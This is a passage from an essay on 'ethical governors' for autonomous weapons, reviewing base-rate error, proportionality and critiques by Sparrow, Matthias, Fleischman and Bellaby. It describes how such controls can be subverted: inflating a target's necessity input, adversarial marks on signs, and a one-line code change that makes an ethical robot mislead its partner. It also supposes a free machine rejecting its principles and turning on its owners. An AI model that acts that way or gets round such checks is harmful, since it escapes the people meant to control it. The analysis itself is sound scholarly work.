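Suppose a robot is watching a town where 1 person in 20 is a combatant, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. Out of 2,000 people, 100 are combatants and 1,900 are civilians. The classifier labels 95 of the combatants as combatants, but it also gives that label to 95 civilians, or 5% of them. Half of the people it labels as combatants are therefore civilians.

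In general, if b is the share of combatants in the population and a is the classifier's accuracy, the share of civilians among those with the label is

(1 − b)(1 − a) / [(1 − b)(1 − a) + b × a].

In a group of 100 combatants and 1,900 civilians, a classifier that is 99% accurate would label 99 combatants and 19 civilians as combatants, so about one in six of the people labelled would be a civilian. Reducing that share to one in a hundred would require about 99.95% accuracy. These figures are invented, and a real classifier would probably not be equally accurate for both groups, but the problem arises wherever civilians greatly outnumber combatants.

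The governor can't catch the classifier's mistakes by applying its rules more carefully. It receives the same assertion, "target is discriminated", for a fighter and for a civilian whom the classifier has mistaken for one. If the rest of the evidence, including their location, is also the same, the governor has to give the same verdict on both.

The certainty score helps only if it is accurate where the robot is operating. Suppose the developers tested the classifier on images in which half of the people were combatants. Of the people it labeled as combatants, 95% really were, so a score of 0.95 would be accurate for that test. In the town, the classifier would give the same score to a label that is wrong half the time, and all 190 people would pass a threshold of 0.9. Engineers could correct the score if they knew what share of the town's population were combatants. But someone would have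 to supply that number too, and in a guerrilla war an army may have little idea what it is.

Arkin's robot may manoeuvre for a better view, which should help when the problem is distance or bad light, but not much when a civilian really is carrying a rifle.

### Facts that a camera does not record

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow separates recognising an object from knowing what it means. A robot doing the work of a Reaper drone in Afghanistan would have to distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from many angles and while moving. It would also have to find and count unarmed people, including children, to estimate civilian harm. Even in 2016, Sparrow allowed that better computer vision might make recognition manageable.

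Better vision would help much less with the second problem. As Sparrow points out, men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour, towns park decommissioned tanks in playgrounds, and peacekeepers may operate near the enemy. A classifier could identify every rifle and tank correctly and still be wrong about which were lawful targets, because that depends on who is fighting whom and often on local politics.

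Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so whether a person is a lawful target can change. A farmer who buries a bomb in a road is a lawful target while he is digging. If he has no other part in the fighting, he is generally not a lawful target the next morning, when he is ploughing his field with the same spade on his cart. The robot would need information about what he is doing and why, as well as who he is.

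Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that engineers lack a definition of "civilian" that they could translate into code. The Protocol defines civilians negatively, as people who are not in any of the listed categories of combatants, so a programmer can't give the robot a set of visible features to look for.

Soldiers must not attack even a correctly identified combatant if he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Engineers could teach a robot to recognise a white flag, and Sparrow considers a convention under which soldiers would carry electronic "surrender beacons". Neither would help a man who fell unconscious before he could surrender, and a computer may find him hard to distinguish from a soldier lying in ambush. Similarly, a warship holed below the waterline may need its entire crew just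 to stay afloat, yet its radar and infrared profile may not have changed.

Arkin's rule for surrendered and wounded targets works only if the evidence generator posts the right assertion. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a computer making these distinctions without human-level general intelligence. That is a prediction, and a narrower system might learn to recognise many ordinary cases of surrender or injury. His examples better support the more modest claim that the governor needs facts about people's intentions and circumstances that a label such as "combatant" leaves out.

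### Comparing deaths with military advantage

Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm (deaths, injuries and damaged buildings) against military advantage, which might be a day's delay to an enemy advance. The two have no common unit, so better estimates of either one don't determine how much harm a given advantage would justify.

Sharkey distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to reduce civilian harm once someone has decided to attack, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or another angle of approach. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth the harm that remains. The prototype's collateral damage estimator addresses only the easy problem. For the hard one, the prototype relies on the target's necessity number and the table of limits.

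A single number also leaves out much of what the comparison requires. Sparrow lists several things on which the permissible number of civilian deaths depends:

- the advantage that destroying the target is meant to bring
- other ways of attacking the target, and the weapons available
- the consequences of not attacking now, including whether another chance is likely
- other ways of achieving the same military aim

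Suppose a convoy is carrying ammunition to a besieged garrison. Planners give the convoy a high number because the garrison is about to run out. An hour later the garrison surrenders, and the ammunition no longer matters much. Unless someone lowers the number, the governor will allow as much civilian harm as before. The robot could update the number itself, but only if it understood how the battle was going, how the enemy might respond and what the wider campaign was meant to achieve.

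Human commanders have no formula either, and two competent officers may disagree about the same attack. So the lack of a common unit doesn't show that people judge proportionality better than machines do. In Arkin's design, though, people make the difficult comparison when they fill in the table and assign the number. The governor then applies their answer to a situation that may have changed.

### Settings with few civilians

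Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that many military tasks need much less of this knowledge. Sparrow, who supports a ban on other grounds, takes this reply seriously. Submarines meet few civilians underwater. In air-to-air combat, attacks on artillery and the suppression of air defences, military systems are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones. Tanks have distinctive outlines and heat signatures, and so do warships to a lesser extent. He writes that existing systems can make such distinctions reliably, and that robots might even do better than people in these settings.

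The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a patrol area contains 2,000 objects, nine out of ten of them military, and the robot uses the same classifier, which is right 95% of the time. It correctly labels 1,710 of the 1,800 military objects and wrongly labels 10 of the 200 civilian ones as military. Only about one in 170 of the objects labeled military is civilian, compared with one in two in the town.

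Some difficulties remain even in a restricted setting. A weapon that homes in on radar emissions can identify an air-defence radar quite well without detecting that the radar is beside a block of flats. Sparrow adds that a restricted area does little to help a robot recognise an enemy who has surrendered or is too badly damaged to fight. He thinks a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce attacks on illegitimate targets, especially if civilians have enough warning to leave, though he acknowledges that relying on such warnings is controversial.

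Some evidence suggests that armies are moving in this direction. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* relays a report from the *Eurasia Times* that Russia deployed four Marker ground robots in eastern Ukraine in February 2023, with neural networks for detecting and destroying targets, above all tanks. This evidence is weak because it is a second-hand description of equipment. To judge whether target recognition works in war, we would need to know how often a system chose the wrong target and how many civilian vehicles it passed.

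The reply supports some autonomous weapons better than it supports an ethical component inside them. If planners send a robot into an area of sea where almost everything is a warship, most of the protection for civilians comes from their choice of area. A governor could still stop the robot from leaving that area. In the crowded town, where an independent check on targets would be most valuable, the governor has the least reliable information.

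### Matthias on the governor metaphor

The people who supply the rules can make honest mistakes, but Andreas Matthias, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argues that they also have an interest in getting the rules wrong. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the image of a governor "dangerously misleading". The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may wreck his own mill. An army, however, will sometimes want to make an attack that its ethical governor should stop. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

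He developed the point in a German magazine interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He said morality is supposed to be impartial, but an impartial program would occasionally favour the enemy, and no army would want that. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, the public can't hold them to account, and nobody outside the project checks whether the code matches the rules.

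An army could get a different verdict from the governor by changing its inputs, without tampering with the software. If planners raised a target's necessity from 2 to 5, the governor would drop its limit on collateral damage, and its records would show that it had followed every rule.

Still, Matthias probably overstates the clash of interests. He told Reisener and Lehr that the military has no interest in whether such a program really works morally. But armies have reasons to avoid killing civilians, including legal liability, the support of allies and the danger of creating new enemies, and American forces chose not to bomb the funeral on which Arkin based his first test case. The clash is a reason for outside inspection more than proof that control is impossible. Matthias also said that independent third parties would have to design the moral software and that the public should be able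 to read it. Publishing the code would have a military drawback, because an enemy could study it too and learn which buildings to park beside to avoid attack.

The 2011 paper also objects that a governor corrects deviations from a "reference ethical action" through negative feedback, as Watt's device corrected the speed of an engine. Matthias argues that this describes moral behaviour poorly because it leaves out conscience and dissent. Although the name "governor" suggests feedback, Arkin's ethical governor checks an attack beforehand and doesn't measure how far an action has strayed. The ethical adaptor, which disarms the robot after unexpected harm, is much closer to a feedback loop. The point about conscience still holds, since neither component can object to its own rules.

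Matthias also accuses Arkin of confusing laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview, he used the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book, as an example. One rule protects civilian objects from attack, but another makes any enemy aircraft over enemy territory a legitimate target, which Matthias takes to include airliners under the control of the enemy's aviation authority. He concluded that such rules contradict each other and can't serve as binding instructions.

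Arkin's design can handle this particular contradiction. Its governor gives prohibitions priority over obligations, so the rule protecting civilian objects would override an order to engage enemy aircraft. This protects the airliner as long as the perception system has labelled it "civilian".

Arkin does not seem to have answered Matthias directly. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four later works that cite *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, and none is by Arkin, though such lists are often incomplete. His general position is that a robot only has to apply precepts humanity has already worked out. That is a fair answer to the complaint about conscience if one wants only a machine that follows rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about interests, because someone still has to choose the precepts and supply the facts.

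### Fleischman's objections from software engineering

William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, doubts that engineers could build the governor even with the best intentions. His paper *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons* starts from work by Gerdes and Øhrstrøm on whether a machine could pass a moral version of the Turing test. They concluded that a formal system covering all moral reasoning would need a complete description of every relevant rule and every relevant feature of the situation, a "God's eye view" of reality. But they thought engineers might still formalise important parts of ethics for a specific context. Fleischman replies that combat is too fluid to be such a context, and that Arkin's goal is therefore impossible.

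This objection does not apply equally to every possible governor. A program that enforces a no-fire zone around a hospital needs the hospital's position and the likely spread of the blast, and can ignore most other facts about the battle. The objection is much stronger against a program that has to decide who is a combatant or how much harm is excessive, because the facts relevant to those decisions have no clear limit.

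Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, also cites a mathematical result by Englert and colleagues. They described a hypothetical case in which a robot has two options, one of them clearly better morally, and proved that no algorithm lets the robot work out which. Their proof relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem). They admit that the case is artificial. The result has little bearing on Arkin's prototype, whose rules are simple combinations of true-or-false assertions that a computer can always evaluate. A designer can also make "do not fire" the default when a calculation doesn't finish in time.

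Fleischman's concern about testing is more practical. He compares the governor to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s (nicknamed "Star Wars"). The software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on that programme, arguing among other things that nobody could test its software realistically before the war in which it had to work. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had proposed that governments test what each autonomous weapon can do, but Fleischman complains that they do not suggest where anyone could run such a test under the conditions of war. Testing the governor's rules on typed-in assertions won't show how often those assertions would be false in a real battle.

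Fleischman also cites a case in which bad data contributed to a disaster. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal, but the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook it for a fighter descending to attack. According to Fleischman, one cause was that the software had used the same tracking label for the airliner and a friendly jet coming in to land. The writer Peter W. Singer had presented the case as an example of people deferring to a computer, while Fleischman considers it at least as much a warning about trusting the software. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the airliner's climb correctly and attributed the misreading to the crew, so the software's share of the blame is disputed.

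Either way, a governor that received "descending enemy fighter" as its evidence would have had no basis for blocking the attack, because its rule protecting civilian aircraft, though correct, would not have applied.

Fleischman's main objections to research on ethical governors would remain even if better sensors made the governors work. He calls the research an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes autonomous weapons look respectable, and he fears that a working governor would make war easier to accept as a permanent condition.

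### Shared or separate perception

The ethical component can get its information about the target from the targeting system's perception, as Arkin's prototype largely does, or from its own sensors and classifier. Arkin planned to add a partial second source by having the governor revise the target's label using intelligence from the military network, but he and his colleagues had not yet settled how it would do this.

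Having the ethical component share the targeting system's sensors and classifier is cheaper, because the robot carries only one set of sensors and engineers maintain only one classifier. The ethical check also adds little delay. But any mistake about the target carries over into the ethical verdict. Such a failure would be hard to notice, because the robot's records would show a legitimate target and no broken rules. The first sign might be a report from someone on the ground who knew the dead. If investigators relied on the robot's labels to count the casualties, they might record dead civilians as fighters and never find the error.

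Separate perception would catch some of these mistakes. In the town example, the first classifier labeled 95 combatants and 95 civilians as combatants. If a second classifier were also right 95% of the time, and its errors were completely independent of the first one's, the two would agree on that label for about 90 combatants and 5 civilians. The share of civilians among the people labeled combatants would fall from half to about one in twenty, but the robot would miss about 10 in every 100 combatants instead of 5.

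Engineers would struggle to make two classifiers fully independent, because classifiers trained on similar images will often fail on the same people. If the second one also misclassified half of the 95 civilians, about a third of the people flagged by both would still be civilians. Two excellent cameras would not prevent the error about the herdsman, because both would correctly detect his rifle. To catch that error, the ethical component would need a different kind of information, such as local intelligence about who he is or a longer record of what he has been doing.

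A second system adds weight, expense and power consumption. Designers must also decide what the robot does when the two systems disagree. If it always holds its fire, it will lose some lawful targets. If it refers the decision to a human, it needs a radio link and time, which autonomous weapons are supposed to do without. The advantage is that many failures would appear as disagreements before the robot fired, so engineers could count them in trials and investigate the cause. Errors common to both systems would remain hidden.

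The sister ships of the *Vincennes* provided something like a second perception system. By Fleischman's account, almost everyone on those ships and most of the crew of the *Vincennes* itself were reading data that correctly identified the airliner, but nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistaken identification. A separate perception system therefore protects people only if a disagreement stops the attack.

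The second condition holds for the governor's simpler rules, as long as someone keeps the maps current and the robot can determine its location. Meeting it for discrimination in a crowded place would require at least a separate source of evidence, including facts that no camera records. For proportionality, better sensors can improve the estimate of harm, but people would still have to compare that harm with the military advantage.

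## Refusing orders and being overridden

The third condition is that an attack does not happen if the ethical component forbids it. Arkin wants this up to a point, since he would give robots "the right to refuse an order" that is unethical. But in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* he listed, among the arguments against such robots, "a robot refusing an order" and the risk that "immoral, irresponsible, or reckless" people would control the overrides. The first worry is a reason to let humans override a robot's refusals, and the second is a reason to prevent any commander from doing so. Arkin wrote that he had no space to treat the objections fully, though he thought good design could deal with some of them.

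His prototype favours human authority. Two people can override the governor's refusal, so the robot's "right" to refuse only makes them stop, read and sign. A soldier's right is stronger, because an unlawful order remains unlawful however many officers countersign it.

### Four degrees of authority

An army could give the component more or less authority than Arkin did. The least authority is *advice only*, where the component issues a warning and a human or the targeting software decides. "Autonomy" is the wrong word for this arrangement, because the component decides nothing. If the warning goes to a human who then decides, the weapon no longer has lethal autonomy. If it goes to the targeting software, nothing stops that software from attacking anyway. A human can correct the component's mistakes and hold fire for reasons that no rule mentions, but may stop reading the warnings, especially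 if most of them turn out to be false.

In Arkin's design, the governor can veto an attack but humans can lift the veto, so it is autonomous in the engineer's sense only as long as nobody intervenes. Suppose the robot's map still shows a hospital that closed a year ago, and enemy artillery is now firing from the empty building. The governor blocks the attack, and the operators can see why and correct the error. But people are most likely to ask for an override when they badly want the attack, and the two people who must sign for it may belong to the same unit and be under the same pressure. If combat becomes too fast for remote operators, as Arkin expected, it will be much too fast for two people who have to read a list of broken rules, so the override would mostly be useful for slow, planned attacks. If the radio link fails, nobody can lift the veto.

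A *veto that humans cannot lift* meets the third condition most fully. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard argue that the legal duty to take precautions before attacking will require future commanders to use machines that can reject human orders, and to respect the refusals. They propose a chain of separate checks, each performing a single computation. One would look for signs that an order was motivated by revenge or self-preservation, and the machine would reject an order affected by human error even if it was lawful.

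How often a robot refused orders would depend on which country's rules its designers followed. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey an order only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and useful to the service. A robot built to the German standard would presumably refuse more often, so two allies that bought the same weapon could need different settings.

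They compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake before the aircraft loses lift. The comparison is good, but it also shows what can go wrong. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX fleet in 2019. The software had pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, and the crews of two aircraft failed to regain control. A veto that nobody can lift is reliable only if its information is accurate, and the governor's information about people is often poor.

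Arthur Holland Michel objects in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that preventing a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling that person to comply with it. He is responding to Amnesty International's complaint that autonomous weapons cannot refuse an illegal order, which suggests that weapons able to refuse would be less objectionable. A commander who orders an unlawful strike and is refused has not followed the law, even though the result looks the same from outside. Holland Michel thinks the problem grows as the refusals become more explicitly about law, because the human has less and less opportunity to choose compliance.

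The result matters far more to the people in the building than whether the commander chose to obey the law. But the objection also matters in practice, because a commander who relies on the weapon to refuse bad orders may take less care over which orders to give, and the next weapon might lack the same checks. This is less of a problem with Arkin's veto, which operators can lift, because operators who read which rules an attack would break and then abandon it have made their own choice.

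The greatest authority would be the power to order attacks. Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine could give orders to human soldiers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), the Australian defence researchers Galliott and Scholz say that one benefit of highly capable ethical machines is that they would ensure "ethically obligatory lethal action", even where the engineers had not foreseen the need for it. One can imagine a robot that sees gunmen closing in on a village while its operators are out of contact.

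They describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced step towards such a machine, but it can't start attacks and only checks those that the controller proposes. If it could start them, it could reasonably be called autonomous, but it would also have to select targets. That would make it a second attacking component and undo the separation that Arkin wanted.

The law gives a further reason to avoid this. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that the laws of war permit force against legitimate targets but do not require it. In a blog post on the same argument, they describe the law as a ceiling on harm. Soldiers usually do less harm than the ceiling allows, because they sometimes spare an enemy out of pity, out of political prudence or for no clear reason. A weapon ordered to attack every lawful target it finds would raise the actual harm to the ceiling without breaking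 the law. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that engineers might one day build a weapon that sometimes refrains, but they see few signs that anyone plans to. They also think advice-only systems largely avoid the objection, since a human can still decline a recommendation to attack. They are unsure that the evidence supports the common fear that people will approve whatever the machine recommends.

### When holding fire costs lives

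Much of the appeal of a veto is that wrongly blocking an attack does less harm than wrongly allowing one. When the component blocks an attack it should have allowed, the army loses an opportunity but can often try again later. An attack that it should have blocked kills people who had a right not to be attacked. The law also favors restraint, since it rarely obliges anyone to attack, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A robot that held its fire too often might lose a battle but would seldom break the law.

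Arkin relies on this asymmetry when he argues that a robot can risk holding fire because it need not protect itself. The argument works when only the robot is in danger, but a robot that holds fire while guarding a field hospital against truck bombs also puts the patients at risk.

Suppose a truck ignores the warnings and keeps coming. The rule for setting a confidence threshold, p > H / (H + B), works here too, with p as the probability that the driver is a bomber. If one counts nothing but innocent lives, the harm H of shooting an innocent driver is 1, and the benefit B of stopping a bomber is n, the number of people he would kill. Firing then does better on average when

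p > 1 / (n + 1).

With four people at risk, the robot should fire if the probability is above 20%. A confidence threshold of 90%, which might be sensible for an ambush on a road, would lead to more deaths here. But with 99 people at risk, the same formula would have the robot fire at a probability just above 1%, killing almost 99 innocent drivers for every bomber. Few people would accept that, even though the total number of deaths would be slightly lower. Most of us think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, and a count of deaths doesn't include this difference. So the asymmetry still holds in cases of defence, but it is weaker, and someone has to decide how much weaker before the robot goes on guard.

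For some defensive weapons, wrongly holding fire is usually the more dangerous mistake. A warship that fails to shoot at an incoming missile can lose sailors, while firing wrongly usually just wastes ammunition because nobody is aboard the target. The exception is when the approaching object turns out to be an airliner, as in the *Vincennes* case.

### Bellaby's dilemma

All four arrangements assume that humans write the principles. The political theorist Ross Bellaby argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) that such a machine only *acts autonomously* and does not *have autonomy*. A machine acts autonomously when it makes decisions without oversight, following a framework that people gave it. To have autonomy, it would need to reflect on that framework and be able to reject or rewrite any part of it, including the most basic assumptions.

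In Bellaby's view, machine learning doesn't turn an automated weapon into an autonomous one. *Signature strikes* are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern that an army associates with militants. A drone that carries out these strikes might learn to recognise patterns that no programmer wrote down. Bellaby would still call this complex automation, since people chose what counted as a correct answer in training.

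He argues that this distinction creates a dilemma. If a weapon merely acts autonomously, it remains an extension of the people who built and deployed it, and they stay responsible for harm they could neither control nor reasonably predict. If it has autonomy, it may reject its principles and turn against its owners, which makes it too unreliable to arm. He considers such machines fantastical anyway.

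Bellaby's description of the bound machine is accurate for the systems that engineers have built. For instance, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* acknowledges that its language for programming ethical robots assumes people have already decided the priorities, and that it cannot reason from first principles. But a machine can be its makers' instrument and still bind the person who uses it, which is all the third condition requires. A time lock on a bank vault has no will of its own, but it still stops the manager from opening the vault at midnight. Bellaby does show that the ethical component applies the judgement of whoever wrote its rules, so an army should not present the component's refusals as the weapon's own conscience.

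Bellaby argues that the free machine would have trouble finding a starting point, because it would need a principle by which to judge its other principles, then another by which to judge that one, and so on without end. Wherever it stopped, its conclusions might alarm its owners. If it started from an impartial right to life, it would value enemy lives as much as those on its own side and might decide that killing its owners would do less harm overall. It might also start weighing hunger or global warming against the war.

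Armies already arm people who can refuse orders, which counts against Bellaby's claim that autonomy and weapons should not be combined. He notes that soldiers always have the option of refusing an order and have a duty to refuse an unjustified one, but he uses them to show how far machines fall short of autonomy. Soldiers occasionally desert, mutiny or shoot their officers, and governments accept that risk.

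A free machine might be worse than a human soldier for two good reasons. First, armies know roughly what to expect of soldiers, who share loyalties and fears with their commanders, train together for months, and know they could be court-martialed. None of this may be true of a machine. Second, soldiers change their minds one at a time, whereas a thousand robots running the same program might all reach the same conclusion at once. These reasons justify much more caution with machines, and perhaps keeping them unarmed. But they concern how machines are likely to behave, and don't show that the capacity to reject a principle is itself incompatible with carrying a weapon.

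Bellaby also holds machines to a higher standard of autonomy than people, since nobody revises all of their basic assumptions. He writes that a soldier's limits, unlike a machine's, are not built into the fabric of his being, yet he also says that humans judge moral questions from considerations they have simply by being human. If people can be autonomous with starting points they did not choose, it is not clear why a machine could not be.

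The dilemma also leaves mostly open how much power the machine has. A machine that revised its own principles but could only block shots would be an unreliable weapon, and dangerous to anyone who depended on it for protection, but it could not start killing its owners. The free machine is frightening mostly because it has the power to attack.

### Weapons that can only withhold

Galliott and Scholz propose a "minimally-just" weapon that is limited in this way, though with fixed rules. A human chooses the target. The weapon flies towards it, but abandons the attack and switches to a failsafe if it detects an unexpected protected object or behaviour in the target area. It checks for a short list of things, such as a Red Cross symbol, the location of a school or religious site, or a signal of surrender. It doesn't estimate proportionality and never begins an attack. The design is meant for cases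 like a guided bomb heading for a railway bridge as a passenger train starts to cross.

By contrast, they call Arkin's governor *maximally-just*, because it has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality and the rules of engagement. They argue that this complexity creates more opportunities for fatal errors, and that people who rely on such machines may lose some of their skill at moral decisions. The minimal version needs much less information. Its failures are also less serious, because if the weapon fails to detect a red cross on a roof, it does what an ordinary bomb would have done. The remaining danger is that commanders may come to expect the weapon to notice such symbols.

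An enemy could exploit the list by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is perfidy, a breach of the laws of war, and that the Red Cross could check suspicious sites against its own records. Their weapon would also respond only to *unexpected* symbols, so if planners already know about the cross on a truck and have judged it false, the attack continues. This counters the trick, but it also lets people lift the veto in advance by recording a real hospital's symbol as expected. Galliott and Scholz want the weapon to keep a log for later review, which would at least leave evidence.

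Galliott and Scholz also consider attacks on image recognition. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and a neural network read every one as a speed-limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues found that standard detectors, which first have to locate a sign in a scene, still recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz side with Lu's team but say that more research is needed. They recommend publishing the code and images so that anyone can look for weaknesses, though this would also let an enemy look for them.

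*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes a civilian version of the weapon that can only withhold fire, a gun that locks itself when firing would be wrong. Its example is the 2019 shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In the paper's alternative history, the software detects that the rifle is in the gunman's car, rules out self-defence and locks the rifle while it is in the car park.

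They ran two simulations with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises written in formal logic. In one simulation, the program proves that the gunman's shot is forbidden because it would prevent an innocent person from achieving any of their goals. It finds no justification that overrides the prohibition, so the gun locks. In the other, a police officer aims at the gunman, and locking the officer's gun would cost the lives of four members of law enforcement. Here the program proves that it must not lock the gun. It uses a version of the *doctrine of double effect*, an old principle about when one may do something that has both good and bad effects. The action is permissible if

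- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount;
- the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones;
- the agent would rather not have to do it.

The officer's shot may not meet the fourth requirement, since hurting the gunman looks like the means of saving the others. Defenders of the doctrine usually answer that the officer intends to stop him, not to kill him.

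The program took less than a second to prove that the gunman's weapon must lock and three seconds to prove that the officer's must not. Bringsjord and colleagues ran unoptimised code on a laptop, so a real product would probably be faster. Even so, three seconds is a long time in a gunfight, and their design blocks the shot unless the program can find a justification for it.

Getting the premises will be harder than speeding up the proof. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that the software must find out what the person holding the gun intends. In the simulations, the program started from formal statements about the goals and intentions of the people involved. A real gun would have to infer them from sensor data, and a frightened shopkeeper and a robber may hold a pistol in much the same way. This makes the self-locking gun far more ambitious than the minimally-just weapon, which only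 has to recognise a symbol or a place.

They answer the objection that hackers would remove the software by saying that engineers could build the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they concede that the problem needs longer discussion. They also suggest that if manufacturers leave the software out, ethical AI elsewhere in a city could watch for illegal weapons and stop the people carrying them. That would require surveillance of a whole city, which goes well beyond a lock on a gun.

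The minimally-just weapon probably has the most coherent ethical component of all the proposals. It has few rules, it can get much of the information it needs, and its refusal takes effect immediately. But it achieves this by giving up lethal autonomy, the other half of Arkin's pairing, since a human still selects the target.

Engineers could put the same veto on a weapon that finds its own targets, and it would work the same way but protect people much less. When an officer has chosen the target, someone has already considered whether the man with the rifle is a fighter or a herdsman, and the veto adds a final check for a red cross or a white flag. When the weapon chooses, nobody has considered this, and the veto wouldn't protect a herdsman who shows neither sign. The minimal veto is therefore useful alongside human judgement about targets, but is a poor substitute for it.

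### Reversing an ethical robot

How reliable any veto is also depends on how easily someone can change the software behind it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots and a simplified shell game. One robot stood in for a human player and had to walk to one of two marked spots on the floor, without knowing which brought a reward and which a penalty. The other robot acted as its assistant and knew which spot was correct.

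The assistant ran an *ethical layer* that worked much like Winfield's consequence engine. About once a second it considered five options: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point to the left or point to the right. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the player would follow any pointing. It then scored each robot's predicted position by its distance d, in metres, from the wrong spot:

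q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player who ends up on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away from it scores almost 1. The assistant carried out the option with the highest total, as long as the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code, which determined what the total was:

| Version | Total to maximise | If the player heads for the wrong spot | If the player heads for the correct spot |
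|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Waves and points to the correct spot | Does nothing |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Walks to the correct spot itself | Walks to the correct spot itself |
| Aggressive | The player's score with a minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the wrong spot |

The assistant behaved as the table describes in three repetitions of each case. The test was small and involved no weapons, and a robot programmed to trust the assistant stood in for the human. But the demonstration's main point doesn't depend on the number of trials. To help the player, the assistant needed information about which spot was correct, where the player was heading and how the player would respond to advice. With only a minus sign added, the aggressive version used the same information to make the player lose.

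Vanderelst and Winfield considered a defence in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse is beyond engineering and needs regulation and legislation. The unalterable hardware that Bringsjord and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it could stop a gun's owner from changing its rules but not a manufacturer from installing different ones. An ethical component can therefore constrain the soldier who fires the weapon, and perhaps the commander who sends it out, but not the organisation that writes the code.

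## Writing moral judgement as rules or learning it from examples

The people who write a weapon's rules can't foresee every situation it will face. Soldiers use moral judgement in unforeseen situations, as Orwell did when he held his fire. A machine that could do this would have much more ethical autonomy than Arkin's robot, which only follows rules.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that no machine could have it. John Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out their *uncodifiability argument* in three steps:

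1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise it.

If Purves and his colleagues are right, autonomous weapons will make moral mistakes however good their sensors become. A robot makes an *empirical* mistake when it takes a herdsman for a fighter, and a *practical* mistake when it decides correctly but fires too late. It makes a *moral* mistake when it has the facts right but draws the wrong moral conclusion from them. They concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do, but they think moral mistakes follow from what a programmed machine is, so no advance in AI would remove them.

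### Where the argument comes from

The claim that nobody can write morality down as rules is much older than the debate about robots. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell credits Aristotle with the view that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell argues that if someone tried to turn a good person's outlook into rules, however subtle, cases would always turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

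Jonathan Dancy goes further by defending *moral particularism*, the view that people judge each case by its details without relying on any general principles. For example, the fact that an enemy soldier is running may be a reason to spare him if he is fleeing, but a reason to shoot him if he is carrying a message to the artillery.

Purves and his colleagues base their claim about machines on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to work from a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions.

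Doubts about writing moral judgement as rules also have support among philosophers who believe in general principles. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that "rules of conduct cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". W. D. Ross thought that several duties often apply at once, and that a person can only study the situation until they form an opinion about which is most pressing. A Kantian asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. But someone has to formulate that principle first, and "shoot enemy soldiers" and "shoot a man who is struggling with his trousers" both describe what Orwell could have done.

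The remarks of Mill, Ross and the Kantians are good evidence that people need judgement to apply principles, but it doesn't follow that no program could exercise that judgement.

### Two meanings of "codifiable"

Orwell's soldier is a good test of whether better rules could replace judgement. Suppose engineers add a rule against shooting a man who is holding up his trousers. The next such man may be running towards an unmanned machine gun, so they add an exception. But the machine gun may be broken, so they have to add an exception to that exception.

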